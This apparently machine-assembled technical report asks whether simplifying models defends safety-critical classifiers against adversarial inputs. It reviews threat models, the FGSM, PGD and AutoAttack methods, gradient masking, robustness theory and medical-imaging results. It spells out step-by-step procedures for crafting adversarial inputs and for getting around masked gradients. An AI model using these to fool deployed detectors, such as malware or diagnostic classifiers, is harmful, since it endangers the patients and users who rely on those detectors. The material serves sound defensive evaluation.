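# Model simplification as a defense against adversarial inputs in safety-critical AI: costs, benefits and limits

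## Adversarial inputs, model simplification and how resistance is measured

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to make an AI system produce an error. The system is usually a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of several classes, such as tumour or no tumour, malware or harmless file, stop sign or speed limit sign. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice. Model simplification means any step that reduces what a model can compute or the information it uses, for instance by giving it fewer parameters, fewer inputs or a more rigid form. It is used as a defense in the hope that a simpler model gives an attacker less to exploit.

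In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues trained a deep learning model to detect breast cancer in mammograms. They then used generative networks, which produce convincing artificial images, to add cancerous-looking tissue to healthy scans and remove it from scans of patients who had cancer. The model had correctly classified 363 of 438 test images, but it misclassified the altered versions of 251 of those (69.1%). Five radiologists who looked for fakes caught between 29% and 71% of them.

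Would a simpler model have held up better, and how much accuracy would it have cost? Researchers have had reasons to expect either answer. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, a 2025 paper of that title, recounts work by Ma and colleagues, who found medical images easier to attack than ordinary photographs and suspected oversized networks as one cause. On the other side, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, concluded that a network needs far more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images. (Capacity is the range of functions a model can fit, which its architecture and number of parameters roughly set.)

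This report considers only inputs that someone alters at the time of use, which security researchers call evasion. Poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself, is a separate problem with different defenses.

### The first reports

The earliest adversarial attacks targeted simple models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes demonstrations from 2004 against linear classifiers in spam filters. Linear classifiers are among the simplest models, since they only multiply each input feature by a fixed weight and add up the results.

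Research on the subject grew quickly after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the same weakness in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would move an image into a class of their choice, and found a barely visible one for every sample they tried. Random noise was much less effective. Networks still classified handwritten digits correctly about half the time under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, while deliberate changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

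The team's measurements on digits are relevant to simplification. For each model, the team recorded the average change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, that reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. A linear classifier with about 7,800 weights needed a change of 0.062, and a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, and so about 89,000 weights, needed 0.058. Having eleven times as many weights therefore made almost no difference. Weight decay, a training penalty that pushes weights towards zero, had a larger effect. An extreme setting more than doubled the change the linear classifier needed, to 0.14, but it also nearly tripled the classifier's test error on unaltered digits, from 7.4% to 20%. The network's test error was 1.64%.

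### What the attacker may do

Readers can check a claim of resistance only if they know which attacker it covers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore ask that every defense include a threat model that specifies the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Attackers' goals differ by setting. A malware writer wants the detector to pass a malicious file as harmless and has little use for the opposite error. In the mammogram study, the overall figure of 69.1% combines both kinds of error. The alterations concealed 42 of the 44 cancers that the model had detected (95.5%) but produced a false alarm on only 209 of 319 healthy scans (65.5%). The higher rate is more relevant to a hospital that mainly fears missed cancers.

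Capabilities usually take the form of a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon): the largest change that the attacker may make. The size of a change depends on the norm, the rule for measuring it. If δᵢ is the change to feature i, the three common rules are:

- **l∞**: the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. The attacker may move every feature, but none by more than ε.
- **l2**: the straight-line distance, √(Σ δᵢ²). The attacker may spread the change thinly or concentrate it.
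- **l0**: the number of features changed, whatever the size of each change.

A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers. A common l∞ limit for such images is 8 steps on the usual 0–255 scale, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing every number by that amount produces a change of about 1.74 in l2 and 3,072 in l0. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 produces a change of 1 in all three norms, which is tiny in l0 but far beyond the usual limit in l∞. A model can therefore do well under one norm and badly under another, so results in different norms cannot be compared directly.

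Norms also describe many real attackers poorly. Carlini and colleagues point out that a malicious program only has to keep working and escape detection, however far it is from its original in any norm. They defend small budgets as a minimum test, since a model that fails it will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too. The mammogram edits, which changed the anatomy that a diagnosis depends on, do not fit a small budget. The tricks that Vassilev and colleagues report from a commercial detector of phishing pages do not fit one either. An analysis found about 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimization.

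Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker does not, but may be able to send the model inputs and read its outputs. In a transfer attack, an attacker who lacks access to the target trains a substitute model, computes altered inputs on it and uses them against the target. This works because different models often make the same mistakes. An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defense under test. Like cryptographers, Carlini and colleagues consider it proper to assume that the attacker knows the defense fully, because a method rarely stays secret for long.

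This choice made a large difference for a network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 86.0% under a transfer attack from an ordinarily trained copy of the same network, and 64.2% under one from an independently trained resistant copy. A white-box attack with the same number of steps reduced it to 50.0%. A vendor who reported only the 86.0% would be giving an accurate figure, but one that applies only to a very weak attacker.

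### How the standard attacks work

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong the answer is. In most white-box attacks, the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows, for each feature, which direction of small change would raise the loss and how quickly.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, uses that gradient once:

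x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct class, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each feature, so a single step moves every feature by ε, the most the l∞ budget allows, in the direction that increases the loss.

A single step works well if the loss rises in a straight line across the permitted region, and in a deep network it often does not. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps:

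1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move each feature by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. If any feature has moved more than ε from its original value, or out of the valid range, bring it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and start again from new random points if time allows.

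On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, again on the 0–255 scale. The network described above classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Accuracy fell because the attacks were stronger, since the network was the same in each test.

A high robustness figure may reflect a weak attack as easily as a strong model. PGD has settings that a tester can get wrong, and Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two common causes of failure: the fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss, which depends on the scale of a model's scores. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant changes no decisions, but it can shrink the gradient until the computer rounds it to zero and PGD has no gradient to follow. They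 found a published model with this problem, and dividing its scores by a constant made the attack effective again.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose. Two are versions of PGD that begin with large steps, halve the step when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. One uses the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between classes. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes without using gradients and keeps those that help. Croce and Hein applied the set to more than 50 published models. In nearly every case they found lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each model's AutoAttack result. It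 covered more than 120 defenses by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test. It does not replace an adaptive attack, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that no automatic procedure can. They defeated thirteen published defenses whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks, and no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

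### Four ways to score a model

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack causes an error, and testers usually count only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly, with a proof that no change within the budget alters its answer. The certified radius is the largest budget that such a proof covers.

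These can rank two models in opposite ways. Take an invented test of 1,000 images, with a large model and a simplified one:

| Result | Large model | Simplified model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 950 (95%) | 700 (70%) |
| Of these, errors that the attack causes | 475 | 245 |
| Attack success rate | 50% | 35% |
| Correct under attack (robust accuracy) | 475 (47.5%) | 455 (45.5%) |
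| Correct with a proof (certified accuracy) | 0 | 400 (40%) |

The simplified model classifies fewer images correctly under attack than the other model, and far fewer without an attack, yet its lower attack success rate makes it look much safer. That rate is low partly because it excludes the 300 images the model misclassified without an attack. This matters a good deal for simplification because simpler models often lose clean accuracy, and a paper that reports only success rates can make that loss look like greater resistance.

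A model's accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between its certified accuracy and its ordinary robust accuracy, which may be too high because testers may have missed a better attack. The large model's certified accuracy is zero because nobody has proved anything about its resistance, so its accuracy under the worst attack could be anywhere from 0 to 47.5%.

The mammogram model's clean accuracy was 82.9% (363 of 438). After the attack, 112 of those 363 answers remained correct, so robust accuracy on the full test set was about 26%.

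### Adversarial training and gradient masking

Any case for simplification has to compete with adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs generated during training. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a problem with two layers:

minimize over θ the average of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker finds the permitted change that does the most damage, and in the outer part, the defender chooses parameters that keep that damage small. In practice the program runs PGD against the current model on each batch of training examples, updates the parameters on the altered inputs with their correct labels, and repeats. The attack has to be strong. When the team trained with FGSM at large budgets, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of changes FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD.

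On CIFAR-10, the method reached 45.8% accuracy under the 20-step attack, but its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. The extra attack steps also make training compute-intensive. The protection is partial, and *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) cites evidence that chest X-ray classifiers remain vulnerable after this training.

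Many rival defenses stopped only the attacks used to test them. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients become useless to an attack, although inputs that fool the model still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from one leading conference and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and one partly. In the same study, a network trained with Mądry's adversarial training kept 47% accuracy under attack.

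Simplification can mask gradients by accident. Rounding a network's numbers, or replacing the network with a decision tree, makes the output stay flat and then jump, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD makes no progress. Athalye and colleagues get around this by running the model unchanged to get its answer, then substituting a smooth approximation for the operation that causes the jumps when they compute the gradient. An attacker can also compute the attack on a smoother substitute model, or use a method such as Square Attack that needs no gradient.

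They list five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial inputs where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Any of these is a reason to distrust a result, but their absence is weaker evidence that the result is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it does not cover every case of masking.

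### A worked example with a linear model

The effect of simplification is easy to calculate for a linear model. Its score is w·x + b, where x is the list of features, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The model predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. In general, the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. With two classes and a single score, the margin here is the score's distance from zero on the correct side.

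Suppose the attacker may move each feature by up to ε. The worst choice for the model is to move every feature by the full ε against the sign of its weight, and this shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Now compare two models at ε = 0.05:

- With 100 weights of 0.1, the sum is 10 and the shift is 0.5.
- With 10 weights of 0.3, the sum is 3 and the shift is 0.15.

An input with a margin of 0.4 keeps its original answer under the attack only in the ten-weight model. The smallest budget that changes the answer is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights. For this input, that is 0.04 in the model with 100 weights and about 0.13 in the model with 10.

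Resistance depends on the margin relative to the model's sensitivity, meaning how far its score moves for a given change in the input. Having fewer weights does not by itself lower that sensitivity. Ten weights of 1 also sum to 10, so they give the same shift of 0.5 as the hundred small weights. A thousand weights of 0.003 sum to 3 and give a shift of 0.15.

The comparison also assumed that both models have the same margin. Removing 90 features removes whatever evidence they carried, so the model's margins may well shrink. If the ten-weight model's margin fell from 0.4 to 0.1, the shift of 0.15 would defeat it too.

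The effect of simplification also depends on the norm that limits the attacker. If the attacker has an l0 budget of three features and can move each by up to 1, the shift is 0.3 for the model with 100 weights and 0.9 for the model with 10, so at a margin of 0.4 only the larger model keeps its prediction. Relying on a few features is therefore a good defense against small changes to every feature but a bad one against large changes to a few.

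Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to explain why such small changes do so much harm. With n features and an average absolute weight of m, the shift is ε·m·n, which grows with the number of features even though no single feature moves by more than ε. They tested logistic regression, a linear model, on telling handwritten 3s from 7s. An attack with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On all ten digits, the same attack produced errors on 99.9% of images for a shallow linear classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network. These results show that a small, transparent model is not safe by default, but they don't prove that the deeper network was safer, since FGSM is a weak attack on such networks.

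In a deep network, the gradient at each input replaces the fixed weights, so sensitivity varies between inputs. The Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on this sensitivity across all inputs, and it gives a cautious version of the same test. If the margin is large enough compared with the Lipschitz constant times the budget, no attack within the budget can succeed.

### What "simpler" can mean

Engineers simplify models in several ways. They can build a network with fewer layers or units from the start, or compress a finished one. Compression methods include pruning (removing weights, neurons or filters), low-rank approximation (replacing large tables of weights with products of smaller ones), quantization (storing or computing numbers at lower precision) and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Defensive distillation, a variant of the last method, failed against a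 later attack. Engineers can also simplify the task by using fewer input features, coarser inputs or fewer output classes. They can choose a constrained model, such as a linear model, a decision tree or a monotone model, whose score can never fall when a chosen feature rises. They can limit a network's sensitivity directly, or keep it small enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof that it meets a stated property for every input in a region. They can also replace a large language model with a smaller or compressed one.

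"Simple" means something different in each of these cases: few parameters, few inputs, low precision, human readability, a smooth response, or a structure suited to formal proof. A model can have one of these properties without the others. Pruning removes parameters, but the remaining weights may be large and the response steep. A network with strictly limited sensitivity may still have millions of parameters. A decision tree that fits on one page can flip its output when a single feature barely crosses a threshold, and a quantized network has as many weights as the original. Only a limit on sensitivity acts directly on the shift in the worked example. The other properties help to the extent that they lower sensitivity without reducing the margin as much.

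## What theory predicts about model complexity and robustness

Theorists disagree about whether simplifying a model lowers its sensitivity without shrinking its margins just as much. One argument is that a simpler model's outputs change less when its inputs change, so an attacker who can alter an input only by a fixed amount does less damage. The other is that classifying inputs correctly under attack is harder than classifying unaltered ones, and a simple model may lack the capacity to do it. Each argument holds under its own assumptions, and "complexity" means something somewhat different in each.

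### Smaller gradients and less damage

The first argument extends the arithmetic of the linear example to any model with a usable gradient. For a small change δ, the loss at the altered input is roughly the original loss plus δ · ∇ₓL. The most that an attacker with budget ε can add is therefore

largest rise in loss ≈ ε · ‖∇ₓL‖

The measure of the gradient's size depends on the norm that limits the attacker. Under an l∞ budget, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, like the sum of absolute weights in the linear model. Under an l2 budget, it is the gradient's Euclidean length. Halving the gradient's size doubles the budget the attacker needs to cause the same rise.

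Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this bound and tested it on models that distinguished handwritten 8s from 9s. They used five kinds of classifier: linear and curved support vector machines (which look for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between classes), logistic regression, ridge regression, and a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units. They controlled complexity through regularization (training penalties such as weight decay), comparing a weakly and a strongly regularized version of each kind, with settings chosen to give similar accuracy on unaltered images.

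In all five pairs, the strongly regularized version had smaller input gradients and made fewer errors under a white-box attack. The differences were statistically significant over ten random splits of the data. The team found the same pattern with detectors of malicious Android apps, where the attacker could add features to an app but not remove any, so that the app would keep working.

These results support strong regularization rather than small models, since the two neural networks had the same number of weights and differed only in weight decay. Demontis and colleagues also warn that the comparison is valid only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. The weakly regularized logistic regression had the largest gradients of all the digit classifiers but was not the most vulnerable, and nonlinear classifiers tended to resist attack better than linear ones. The study therefore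 does not support replacing a neural network with a linear model.

For random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, the team used transfer attacks. Small changes to the digits were often enough to cause errors. One tree classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests did much better on the Android apps, where the attacker changed only a few features and was unlikely to affect every tree.

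Simple models are also useful to attackers. Transfer attacks computed on strongly regularized models caused more errors on average than those computed on weakly regularized ones. The loss of a weakly regularized model has many small bumps that depend on its particular training examples. An attack can get stuck on one of these bumps and produce an input that may not fool a model whose bumps are elsewhere. A substitute model with a smoother loss leads the attack towards weaknesses that many models share.

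Substitutes trained on a fifth of the available data, about 1,200 images, worked nearly as well as those trained on all of it. An attacker with a modest amount of similar data can thus do real damage without knowing the target's type or sending it any queries. A developer who publishes a small, smooth version of a detector probably also gives attackers a good substitute for the full one.

### Tasks that defeat simple models

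The case for greater capacity starts from tasks that a simple model can do well only when no adversary alters the inputs. Nakkiran (2019) constructed such tasks in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* and proved what simple and complex classifiers can achieve on them.

In one of them, the correct class is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Every feature is also +1 or −1, and each matches the class with probability 0.51, independently of the others. The simple models are linear classifiers, and the attacker may move every feature by up to 0.5. With 100,000 features, the arithmetic is as follows:

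1. A linear classifier adds up all the features. The total averages 2,000 in the direction of the correct class and typically varies by about 316, so the classifier makes an error less than once in a billion inputs. Random noise of the same size as the attack mostly cancels out and does little harm.
2. The attacker moves every feature by 0.5 against the correct class. This shifts the total by 50,000, and the classifier gives the wrong answer almost every time.
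3. Different weights do not solve the problem. The average score is at most 0.02 times the sum of the absolute weights, while the attacker can shift it by 0.5 times that sum, or 25 times as much.
4. A nonlinear classifier first rounds each feature to −1 or +1, whichever is nearer, and then adds them up. A feature that the attacker has lowered from 1 to 0.5 rounds back to 1, so the attack has no effect.

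Linear classifiers on this task also face a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A classifier that uses one feature is correct 51% of the time, with or without an attack, since a shift of 0.5 cannot change the feature's sign. One that takes the majority of three features is correct 51.5% of the time without an attack but only 13.3% of the time under attack, because all three features must then match the class. Nakkiran proves a general version of this trade-off and suggests that something similar may explain why robust models lose clean accuracy in practice. The limit may come from the kind of model engineers use, even if the task allows a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

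The successful classifier in this example is more complex than a linear one, but its extra step is rounding the inputs, which is itself a form of simplification. Nakkiran acknowledges that rounding is an easy solution that works because the features take only two values, and offers a second construction with no such easy solution.

There, the input is a string of random bits plus one extra feature, and the correct class is the result of a very hard calculation on the bits. The extra feature also reveals the class, but only by a small difference. It might be 0.1 for one class and 0 for the other. A classifier that uses only this feature is always right until an attacker who can change it by 0.1 erases the difference. After that, the only way to find the class is to do the calculation, and for suitable functions the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of bits. *Generalizability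 of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) gives a related account of ordinary training, in which a network trained only to reduce its error favours simple features that are easy to fit and neglects complex ones that would survive an attack.

Such constructions prove that robust classification can require more capacity, but not that it does for X-rays or network traffic. Nakkiran concedes that a task as hard as the second is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests that a more realistic version would use a function too hard for networks of a given size. Current models may instead be weak because learning to be robust takes more data or more computation than ordinary learning, and a larger model would not by itself fix either shortage.

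Later work suggests that the extra capacity depends heavily on how much protection the model must provide. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) gives bounds for networks that must correctly classify every training example and every point within some radius of it. The bounds depend on the ratio of this radius to the distance between examples of different classes. For N examples with d features, ignoring constants and logarithms, about √N parameters are enough if the ratio is tiny, which is no more than memorizing the examples without any protection requires. As the ratio approaches 1, the number known to be enough rises to about N·d². For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, these formulas give roughly 245 parameters and 37 billion parameters. The second figure is an upper bound for the worst possible dataset, and the proven minimum is far lower, so it remains uncertain how many parameters wide protection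 requires.

Width is another measure of model size. According to *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025), the width a network needs to memorize its training examples robustly grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples, provided that the robustness radius does not depend on that number. A narrow network could therefore still be robust in this sense.

### The law of robustness

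A more general result comes from Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They consider a model with p parameters that closely fits n examples, each with d features and a partly random label. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant must satisfy

Lipschitz constant ≥ √(n · d / p)

MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 28 by 28 pixels, so n = 60,000, d = 784 and n · d is about 47 million. The law then gives these minimum values:

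| Parameters | Minimum Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 21.7 |
| 1 million | 6.9 |
| 10 million | 2.2 |
| 47 million | 1.0 |

If inputs have a length of about 1 and scores run from −1 to 1, then with a Lipschitz constant of 6.9, a change with an l2 norm of about 0.15 could bring a score of 1 down to 0. With a constant of 1, the change would need a norm of at least 1.

The proof is a counting argument. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so it is very unlikely to match randomly varying labels. The probability that a given function with Lipschitz constant L fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions. For one of them to fit the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the law.

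The theorem holds with high probability over the random choice of training examples, under three main conditions:

- The model fits below the noise level. The noise level, σ², is the average variance of the label once the input is known, and it must be greater than zero. The model's average squared error on the training data must be lower than σ² by some amount g. The full bound also contains the factor g/σ, which the table ignores.
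- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry. This means that for any bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L, the probability that f(x) differs from its average by t or more is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for a fixed constant c. Suitably scaled Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on a sphere qualify, as do mixtures of a limited number of such distributions.
- The parameters are bounded. Each may be no larger than some polynomial in n and d, and a small change in the parameters must produce only a small change in the model's output.

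The formal version also requires independent examples and a sufficiently large d. Without the third condition, a single parameter with enough digits could encode an enormous list of functions, and the number of parameters would not measure the model's complexity. Bubeck and Sellke also construct a three-layer network with unbounded weights for which the law fails.

### What the law leaves open

The law sets a minimum Lipschitz constant for a network of a given size, but no maximum. A network with 47 million parameters may have a Lipschitz constant near 1 or one of 1,000. Bubeck and Sellke show that about n · d parameters are enough for some smooth function to fit the data, but this does not guarantee that ordinary training will find it. Szegedy and colleagues easily fooled large networks, which is consistent with the law.

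The two arguments also use different measures. Demontis and colleagues averaged the gradient over test images, whereas the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere. Bubeck and Sellke note that a model can fit noisy data with an extremely small average squared gradient, as long as it is very steep in a few places. A small model could therefore have a small average gradient and still have a high Lipschitz constant. How much this matters depends on whether an attacker can reach the steep places from realistic inputs, which the law does not determine.

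The law also does not apply to a model that never fits the noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that developers can avoid its conclusion by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, and they cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter in which early stopping helped. Strong regularization can also keep a model from fitting the noise, so the success of the strongly regularized models does not contradict the law. The law still applies to a compressed model that fits the noise. Distilling a large network into a small one lowers the minimum by at most a logarithmic factor in the large network's size. In a pruned network, the number of remaining weights takes the place of p, again apart from a logarithmic factor, so pruning raises the minimum.

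Applying the formula to real data also requires a value for d. The number of pixels is probably much too high, because real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with a lower "effective dimension", and consider values from 15 to 150 for the digits. At one million parameters, these values would reduce the minimum Lipschitz constant from 6.9 to between about 1 and 3. Reaching a constant of 1 would take 0.9 to 9 million parameters, which is roughly in line with the capacity experiments of Mądry and colleagues on the same digits.

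"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" predicts that good robust models for ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion. The paper calls this prediction highly speculative. It assumes that the data has an effective dimension in the thousands, but the paper also cites an estimate of about 40, which would require only 560 million parameters, a size those networks had already reached. The paper favors a higher value because data confined to a small region can behave as if it had more dimensions, but nobody has established the right figure.

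### Weaker assumptions and new data

Real data may not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped that condition and proved a minimum Lipschitz constant of order √(n/p), with no dependence on dimension, for any distribution of inputs in a bounded space. For the digits, the number of parameters needed to permit a Lipschitz constant of 1 falls from 47 million to about 60,000, again ignoring constant factors. The earlier law still holds for data that meet its conditions, but nobody can assume that a model needs n · d parameters without knowing something about the distribution.

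Wu and colleagues proved a second lower bound, of order n^(1/d), that holds for any number of parameters. As examples fill a fixed space, the nearest ones get closer together, and a model that fits their random labels has to change quickly between them. For the digits, n^(1/d) is about 1.01, so this bound barely constrains the model. For a million records with five features each, it is about 16. A larger model does not help in that case, but one that averages over the noise avoids the problem.

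Several papers from 2026 extend the original law:

- *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the limit on the size of the weights for two-layer networks with the common ReLU activation, at the cost of a logarithmic factor.
- Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, covers inputs that concentrate less tightly around their average, models with several outputs, and sequences in which each example depends on the one before.
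- *The Price of Robustness* (2026) contains a version for classifiers. It is closer to most security tasks than the original theorem, which concerns squared error. Again, low training error combined with stable predictions requires on the order of n · d parameters.

All of these concern how a model fits its training data, whereas a user needs it to withstand attacks on new inputs. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two. They consider a model that fits below the noise level by g, has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, and faces an attacker who can move inputs by up to ρ in l2. Its average loss under attack on new data must exceed its loss under attack on the training data by at least

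g − 2Lρ√(σ² − g) − L²ρ²

With σ² = 0.1, g = 0.05, L = 1 and ρ = 0.05, the loss under attack is at most 0.075 on the training data and at least 0.1 on new data, a gap of at least 0.025. A model that has memorized noise will therefore look more robust on its training data than it is in use.

More and colleagues also derive new minimum values for the Lipschitz constant. Across all functions with a given Lipschitz limit, the minimum is still of order n^(1/d), as Wu and colleagues found. Among functions with low loss under attack, which training aims for, the minimum also depends on the attacker's budget. Neither result directly includes the number of parameters, so neither supports the idea that size alone makes a model robust on new data. More and colleagues analyzed only squared loss and ran no experiments.

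### When each argument applies

The law matters more for models with high-dimensional inputs. It is a concern for a network trained on high-resolution scans, although the effective dimension of such scans is hard to estimate. It matters much less for a linear risk score based on 20 laboratory values. With only 21 parameters, such a score cannot memorize random errors in the labels of 60,000 patients, so the law sets no minimum for it. More inputs can also give an attacker more to change, which is a separate reason for caution.

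The law also depends on label noise. If radiologists disagree about 5% of scans and a network matches 99.9% of its training labels, it has probably memorized some arbitrary decisions, and a smaller network would have to be steeper to fit the labels as closely. Developers can estimate the noise by asking several experts to label the same sample, then regularize more strongly or stop training before the training error falls below that level. If the labels are practically certain, the law sets no minimum steepness, and a small, smooth and accurate model may exist.

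It is difficult to know in advance how hard a task becomes under attack, but developers can test for it. They can adversarially train a small and a large model of the same kind on the same data, then compare their accuracy under the same strong attack. If the small model does about as well, the task probably does not need the extra capacity that Nakkiran's argument calls for. If it does much worse, too little capacity is a likely cause. If both do badly, there may be too little data, or no robust classifier may exist for that attack budget.

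The argument from smaller gradients applies only if margins do not shrink just as much, so developers should measure both gradients and margins on held-out inputs before and after simplifying a model.

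## Smaller and shallower neural networks

The most direct way to simplify a neural network is to use fewer layers or fewer units in each layer. With ordinary training, a small network has withstood weak attacks on medical images far better than large ones. Larger networks usually do better after adversarial training, but the gain from extra size is small and depends on which layers are enlarged.

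### Ordinary training on medical images

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, compared five networks on three kinds of medical image:

- **Chest X-rays:** 5,863 greyscale images in two classes, pneumonia and normal.
- **Dermoscopy:** about 17,800 colour images of skin lesions in two classes, melanoma and not melanoma.
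- **OCT (optical coherence tomography):** 84,495 greyscale cross-sections of the retina in four classes, three disorders and normal.

Four of the networks were ResNets with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers. A ResNet consists of residual blocks, small groups of layers that add their input to their output. This addition makes deep networks easier to train. The fifth network, CBR-LargeT, was a plain stack of five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. The team trained every network ten times on different random splits of the data.

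They then ran white-box FGSM and 20-step PGD attacks on about 150 test images per class, with l∞ budgets from 0.01 to 10, apparently on the 0–255 scale. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

| Images and budget | Attack | Five-layer | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, ε = 1 | None | 96.43 | 97.43 | 97.46 | 97.41 | 96.90 |
| | FGSM | 88.83 | 24.63 | 15.13 | 5.77 | 9.37 |
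| | PGD | 88.37 | 15.07 | 7.10 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Dermoscopy, ε = 0.1 | None | 96.40 | 95.53 | 95.03 | 95.07 | 95.20 |
| | FGSM | 92.80 | 66.30 | 49.37 | 53.23 | 49.10 |
| | PGD | 92.63 | 53.30 | 38.17 | 41.83 | 43.63 |
| OCT, ε = 2 | None | 96.30 | 95.53 | 95.03 | 95.07 | 95.20 |
| | FGSM | 88.58 | 63.85 | 63.00 | 67.88 | 68.65 |
| | PGD | 78.35 | 55.85 | 35.23 | 37.98 | 36.13 |

On X-rays, PGD reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to almost nothing by changing each pixel by at most one grey level. The five-layer network lost only eight points and had nearly the same clean accuracy to begin with. (The ResNets' clean accuracies for dermoscopy and OCT are identical to two decimals, which is probably a copying error, so it is less certain that the networks were equally accurate on OCT.)

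These budgets overstate the five-layer network's advantage, because the team picked the ones with the widest gap between the most and least robust networks. The dermoscopy budget is also very small. Ordinary image files store only whole grey levels, so a change of a tenth of a level would disappear when the attacker saved the image.

In experiments by Rodriguez and colleagues, ResNet-8 did best of the four ResNets under PGD on all three kinds of image, but there was no consistent pattern beyond 8 layers. ResNet-50 did slightly better than ResNet-20 on dermoscopy and OCT, and it was the best of the ResNets under FGSM on OCT. These results support a narrower claim than the inverse relationship between complexity and robustness that the paper describes. They also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 15 points for ResNet-50 on dermoscopy.

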